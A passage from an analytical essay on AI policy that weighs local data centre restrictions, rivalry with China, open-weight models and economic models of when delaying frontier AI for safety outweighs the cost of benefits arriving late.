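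Texas matters more because developers want to build so much there. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the main state grid (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The requests add up to several times the grid's record demand, so developers can't expect to build every project. The order could delay about 300 large projects, though it leaves out many others (KERA News 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). In September Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centres (Cobler 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Oregon's governor has asked for a similar pause (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*).

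Most restrictions are local. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that more than 100 local governments have bans or restrictions, and cites polls in which 70 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities. Residents worry mainly about electricity bills, water and land. President Trump said communities that oppose data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*).

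Estimates of how much data center construction opponents have stopped vary widely, partly because they include different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. For the second quarter, Data Center Watch counted 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

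Two estimates cover third-quarter cancellations alone. Relae, a climate consultancy, counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). They were worth $64 billion. Local governments rejected seven and ruled out four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives about $130 billion for the same quarter, twice as much. Its researchers, who survey officials, regulatory filings and local media, believe even this figure is too low because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment.

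Heatmap News puts the value of data centre projects cancelled in the first nine months of 2026 at $260 billion or more. That is about 9 per cent of the $3 trillion in American projects due to start between 2026 and 2030, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan*. At the third quarter's pace, cancellations would reach 17 per cent of that total every year. But a developer who loses one site can try another, so a cancelled data centre may still be built elsewhere.

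The research firm Sightline Climate attributed data centre delays to power supply and permits as well as community opposition, and expected 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity due in 2026 to be late, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. In February the firm had only nine cancelled projects in its database, though more than a quarter of the 110 due to open in 2025 had been late (Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

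Vincent (2026) reports in *CBRE* that data centre construction reached a record in the first half of the year and that only 1.4 per cent of capacity in the main markets was vacant. The Uptime Institute (2026) notes that projects are usually cancelled while developers are still buying land or planning. Cancellations will therefore mostly affect the computing available later in the decade.

A shortage of data centres would have to be large to delay AI much. Suppose developers' computing power doubles every six months, which is Besiroglu's figure for training runs in the decade before 2023. If opposition permanently removed 10 per cent of that power, developers would reach each level of computing power about four weeks late, and if it removed half, six months late. Slowing the growth itself would matter far more. If computing power doubled every nine months instead of six, a tenfold increase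 would take 30 months instead of 20.

These restrictions address real harms to neighbours, so they are closer to safety regulation than to rent-seeking, although those harms aren't the dangers of AI itself. They also create rents, because with so little capacity vacant, a ban on new data centres lets the owners of existing ones charge more.

### Rivalry with China

If American developers slow down by much more than their lead and China doesn't slow down too, Chinese developers will pass them. Amodei puts that lead at a year at most in the usual case. Yet China already has a form of approval regulation. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many AI services to the public. The assessment deals largely with political content, so it is a poor guide to how long a serious safety test would take. But China's example shows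 that a country can require permission before release and stay close to the frontier.

An agreement between the two countries would need a way to check compliance. A training run of 10^27 operations needs about 320,000 chips for three months, assuming the chip used earlier to estimate training costs. At roughly a kilowatt each, they use 320 megawatts, about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor. A government would struggle to hide a site that large. But after five years of algorithmic progress at the rates Erdil and Besiroglu cite, the same result would need only 3,000 to 24,000 chips, which would put the site below New York's 50-megawatt limit.

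The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Britain's failure to keep its spinning machines from spreading abroad is a poor guide to whether this will work, because Slater could carry the design in his head, while the most advanced chips depend on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make. Britain's experience is more relevant to a model's weights, which a thief could carry out on a few hard drives.

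### Open-weight models

Anyone can already download models close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of the best closed ones. On 3 December the leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, puts the typical gap at about four months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

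These gaps between open and closed models depend on the tests used. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring all models with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Still, a rule that kept a dangerous ability out of closed models would probably protect the public for only a few months if open-weight developers were exempt or abroad. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. Even a ban would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

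Slowing the leading AI developers might also slow their followers. Some developers train their models on the outputs of better ones, so they would have less to copy if the best models improved more slowly. Open-weight developers' three-month lag behind the leaders therefore doesn't show how fast they could advance alone.

Open weights undermine rules about using AI much less than they undermine limits on training it. A criminal can run an illegal model at home, but a hospital that replaced its radiologists with one would risk its licence and its insurance, even if training became cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about falling costs therefore gives strong reason to doubt that limits on training would hold, but little reason to doubt the rules that reserve work for humans, which states have seldom repealed.

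### Where medicines and reactors are a good comparison

Drug regulation is a reasonable guide to how approval rules would affect the release of AI models. Drug approval raised development costs and hurt small firms most, and a demanding review of AI models would probably do the same. The comparison fails for competition between countries. When new drugs reached British patients before American patients, Americans went without those treatments, but Britain gained no power over the United States. A government that delays AI may fear for its security as well as its citizens' income, so it will be under more pressure to shorten the delay.

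Nuclear power is the better comparison for data centres. Both take years to build, need local permission and become more expensive when opponents or changing rules delay them. But American utilities gave up reactors when demand was weak and they could burn coal instead, while developers of data centres have more customers than they can serve. Developers can also build elsewhere more easily, because a data centre in Texas can serve New York. A ban in one state therefore costs them less than it would a utility.

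The two technologies also differ in value. Americans spend roughly 2 per cent of national income on electricity, so even if reactors had halved every bill, they would have raised incomes by only about 1 per cent. That made nuclear power fairly easy to give up, especially for people who feared an accident.

Fear might still slow AI as it slowed the building of nuclear reactors. Erdil and Besiroglu think large, visible failures of AI systems could scare people into action, and Chernobyl changed policy in many countries within a few years. But democracies seem to have cut back on building reactors more than other countries did. If an AI accident had the same effect, the countries with the most frightened voters would slow down, and others might take the lead.

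## When is a safety delay worth its cost?

A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe enough to outweigh the loss from benefits arriving late. With American figures for consumption and the value of a life, a one-year delay would have to lower that chance by between 0.1 and about 2 percentage points. The actual reduction depends on what safety researchers achieve in that year, which nobody has measured. A rule that only protects incumbents is never worth the delay, because it holds back the benefits without reducing the danger.

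### What a delay gives up and what it buys

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, mostly from illness and old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) uses the daily figure to argue that delaying AI means losing lives it could save. If AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, about 6 million more people would die for each year of delay, and any income that AI would have added would also be lost. Those people would be as hard to identify as the patients who die waiting for a drug regulator's decision.

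In return, a delay gives people time to find out whether the technology is harmful and to make it less so. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. There is a case for delay if the dangers become clear with time, but a delay may teach very little if they become clear only through use.

### Why the best path can be gradual

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a new technology's risk by waiting. In their model, a planner decides when each sector of the economy should switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. There may be a "disaster", meaning that the technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Some sectors that have switched then can't go back (for example, schools may have come to depend on chatbots), and the damage is greater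 the more capable the technology is. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, even if hardly anybody is using the technology.

If both technologies suit a sector equally well, it should switch when

*N* − *O* > *pλη* × [*O*/(*r* − *g*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *G*)].

*N* and *O* are a year's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the gain from a year's use. On the right, *p* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't go back to the old technology. The bracket is the total loss in that case. It depends on the damage *d* (as a multiple of the sector's output), the discount rate *r* (how much less future income counts), and the growth rates *g* and *G* of the old and new technologies.

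If every sector adopted the new technology at once, a disaster would leave many of them unable to switch back. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where damage would be smallest, and adds others as a disaster comes to seem less likely and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows.

In the paper's example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors can't return to the old technology once they have switched, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The table shows the share of sectors that should have switched, calculated by applying the formula to these values.

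| Years since the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

After the first two decades, the better technology should spread more slowly. Suppose a disaster leaves a sector with a net loss of $1 million a year that grows along with the technology. With a 4 per cent discount rate, the present value of all future losses is $71 million if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and $500 million if it grows at 3.8 per cent. The benefits also grow, but a short delay gives up only a year or so of them, while the damage is permanent in a sector that can't go back to the old technology.

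This result depends heavily on its assumptions. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, the same losses are much closer together, at $29 million and $45 million. Under the formula, the faster technology then reaches every sector within 30 years, while the slower one reaches only 88 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth favours faster adoption where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Their model requires the discount rate to exceed the growth rate, so it can't describe explosive growth. The case for starting gradually is more robust, since it needs only some learning over time and some irreversible damage.

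### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that we learn about harms simply as time passes. He thinks this kind of learning, which he calls "lab learning", works well for medicines, building codes and most physical products, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and change behaviour only after millions have used it.

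Suppose an AI tutor would bring a country $1 billion a year in benefits if every school used it, but has a 35 per cent chance of also doing $3 billion a year of damage to pupils' education. A year of full use loses $50 million on average, so a cautious government might ban it. But suppose a year of full use would also show for certain whether the tutor does damage, and schools could drop it if it did. The government then has a 65 per cent chance of gaining $1 billion in the second year. The average gain over the two years is $600 million, so the government should adopt the tutor in every school at once.

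If schools could never drop the tutor, full adoption would lose $100 million on average over the two years. Starting with half the schools would gain $100 million on average and give an even chance of spotting any damage before the rest joined. So Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversible harm calls for caution, but for him that means a partial release, which produces evidence that a ban would not.

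Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. They study a regulator facing a firm that may know more than the regulator and may ignore some of the harm to others. The policy with the best worst-case result is a speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator changes as evidence arrives. Current proposals for frontier developers set fixed waits of 14 to 90 days, whereas under a speed limit the wait would get shorter if the evidence was good and longer if it was bad.

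Learning by doing is a good argument for releasing AI systems whose worst likely failures people can see and repair. When the feared harm is human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, it is a poor argument for speed, because nobody could use what was learned.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. In the simplest version of the model, people should keep running the AI as long as the growth rate it produces, divided by the yearly risk of extinction, exceeds the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or roughly $250,000 for each year that a 40-year-old has left, which is about six times what an average American consumes in a year ($40,000).

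At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the ratio is 10, which is more than 6, so the AI should run. At 2 per cent, the ratio is 5, so the AI should stop at once.

How long people should run the AI in the safer case depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As people get richer, they gain less from more money and have more to lose by dying. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to them once their consumption has doubled, they should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent.

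In a second version, the only risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting if the alternative is never adopting it.

| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 57% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 27% |

Longer lives make such a difference because they don't lose value as people get richer. Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk in the middle row only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent, whereas halving the death rate raises it to 29 per cent. Medicine is therefore the strongest reason for hurrying, and the case for a delay is much weaker if AI would soon cure common diseases. But narrow medical systems might supply some of those cures without the most dangerous models, which would weaken the argument for hurrying.

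Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, but notes that it may be best to wait while safety work brings the risk down.

### The break-even point for one year

Jones's figures also give a rough test for a one-year delay. Suppose an AI system could arrive now, or a year from now with a lower chance of killing everyone. The delay is worth it if it lowers that chance by more than

*B*/*L* + *m*,

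where *B* is what a year of extra consumption is worth to each person, *L* is the value of a life, and *m* is the share of people who would die during the year but whom the AI would have saved.

If AI raised everyone's consumption by a fifth, a year's delay would cost each American $8,000. Dividing that by $10 million shows that the delay would be justified if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.08 percentage points, or 8 in 10,000. If AI made people five times richer, the delay would cost each person $160,000. People would value that loss at only $64,000 if an extra dollar lost half its worth each time consumption doubled, and at $32,000 if it lost three-quarters. The table gives the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay, in percentage points. The last row adds Jones's assumption that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

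| What arrives a year late | Extra dollars keep their value | Worth a half after each doubling | Worth a quarter after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more consumption | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Five times the consumption | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Five times the consumption and half the deaths | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.82 |

Whether those reductions are large depends on the initial risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a year's delay needs to remove less than a hundredth of that risk to be worthwhile in the top row, and about a twelfth in the bottom right-hand corner. If the chance is 1 per cent, it needs to remove about a twelfth in the top row and four-fifths in the corner. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, a delay isn't worthwhile in the corner even if it removes the risk completely.

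The figures also depend on other assumptions. Most people who die in a given year are old. If the AI gave the people it saved ten more years on average, while a catastrophe took 40 from a typical person, the 0.82 would fall to about 0.45. If future generations together count as much as everyone alive today, all the figures halve, because a catastrophe would take their lives too. In the table, the whole gain arrives at once. If it took decades to spread, losing a year of it would matter less today. For a 90-day wait, the required reductions are about a quarter as large.

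### If AI could end ageing

Bostrom considers a much larger medical gain, supposing that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old. People would live about 1,400 years on average, whereas the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Someone who cared only about the expected length of their own life would accept up to a 97 per cent risk of immediate death, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If AI added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

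Even so, Bostrom often finds a delay worthwhile. When the risk starts high and safety research is making progress, the best wait is usually a few years. He thinks the most useful time to pause is after developers build a system but before they release it widely, because researchers can then test the finished system. In many of his scenarios, pausing then for months or a few years does more good than slowing down earlier.

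His main calculations probably overstate the harm of short delays. To get an average remaining life of 40 years, he assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. But the 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a one-year delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points.

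Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it might form part of a better one. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this view leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks in return for a very long life. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an objection that Bostrom can't answer by calculating average life expectancy.

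### How much safety a year can produce

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, research into better models, and safety research. Gan takes most of his figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group expects developers at full speed to take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts, and it puts the chance of catastrophe at that speed at 75 per cent. It thinks a government cap on risk could cut this to about 40 per cent. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of the remaining danger to produce that improvement.

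At that rate, a year's delay would remove nearly two-thirds of the danger, cutting a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to below 4 per cent. That reduction is larger than every figure in the break-even table. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the chance would fall by about 0.9 points, which is still larger than six of the nine figures. But the 8.3 per cent is derived from a guess about what regulation would achieve, so it isn't evidence that a pause would work.

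Gan's more useful finding is that the safety knowledge gained during a pause depends on how the developer uses its computing power. If the developer stops research and gives all its computing power to customers, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed. If it moves the computing power from capability research to safety research, safety knowledge grows at about twice its usual speed, so the same delay produces more than four times as much. Those ratios also depend on assumed values, but a law that requires only a pause lets the developer choose either option.

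In his main example, the developer spends a year on safety research alone and then resumes its original schedule. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, even with safety research about 30 per cent less productive than in the basic case. Customers get no service for two and a half years and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

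Slowing down can also add danger. A model already in use may do harm for as long as people run it, so a longer wait leaves more time for harm. Gan finds this added danger small if the pause comes early, while models are still fairly weak.

### The probabilities are guesses

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up", but raising the risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the best policy from using AI for decades to not using it at all. Other estimates hardly narrow the range. Gan cites a forecasting group that gives a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the typical AI researcher gives 5 to 10 per cent.

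This is a good reason to distrust any precise release date, but not to reject delay in general. A government that refuses to wait is also relying on a guess, which is that the danger is too small or safety research too slow for waiting to help. The break-even figures at least show what each side has to believe.

Governments already spend heavily to reduce uncertain risks. According to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of national income during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. By the usual value of a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In most of the cases Jones considers, it would be worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year to reduce the danger from AI, even without counting future generations. A government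 that is unsure about a delay could begin by funding safety research, which doesn't make anyone wait for AI's benefits.

Tests also reduce the reliance on guesses. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers test a finished system repeatedly and release it sooner if it passes. The tests improve the result even though he assumes they are crude. They can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but not a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk.

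### If other countries carry on

A delay in one country improves safety less if developers elsewhere continue. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and half of it comes from developers whom the rule doesn't reach. A year's delay that would otherwise have lowered the chance by 6 percentage points would then lower it by about 3. That is still more than the reduction needed to break even in the table, but the gain could disappear if a less careful rival took the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped completely, so Gan treats a year as the longest delay a government can risk.

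People in the slower country may also lose less from the delay, because they can often buy foreign AI or use medicines it helped discover. But the country still loses influence over how safely others build AI.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Work may move into secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while training is on hold, so that AI jumps ahead suddenly when the pause ends. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when a pause is needed.

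### Delay without safety

Bostrom also warns of "safety theater", rules that add cost and slow useful applications without reducing the real risks. Rent-seeking regulation has this effect by design. Suppose a law delays cheap AI legal advice by a year, which costs each person who would have used it $100 and doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. The law fails the break-even test, however much its supporters fear AI. Lawyers keep part of the $100 as rent, minus what they spend lobbying for the law.

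Such a law may also hold back the wrong uses. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that firms first adopt a technology in sectors where their own losses would be small, and these may be the sectors where the damage to everyone else is greatest. One of their examples is AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. They suggest that regulators keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe, and leave the others free to use it. Lobbying tends instead to protect the sectors with the best-organised incumbents, so it might delay automated cranes at ports for years without slowing the spread of disinformation.
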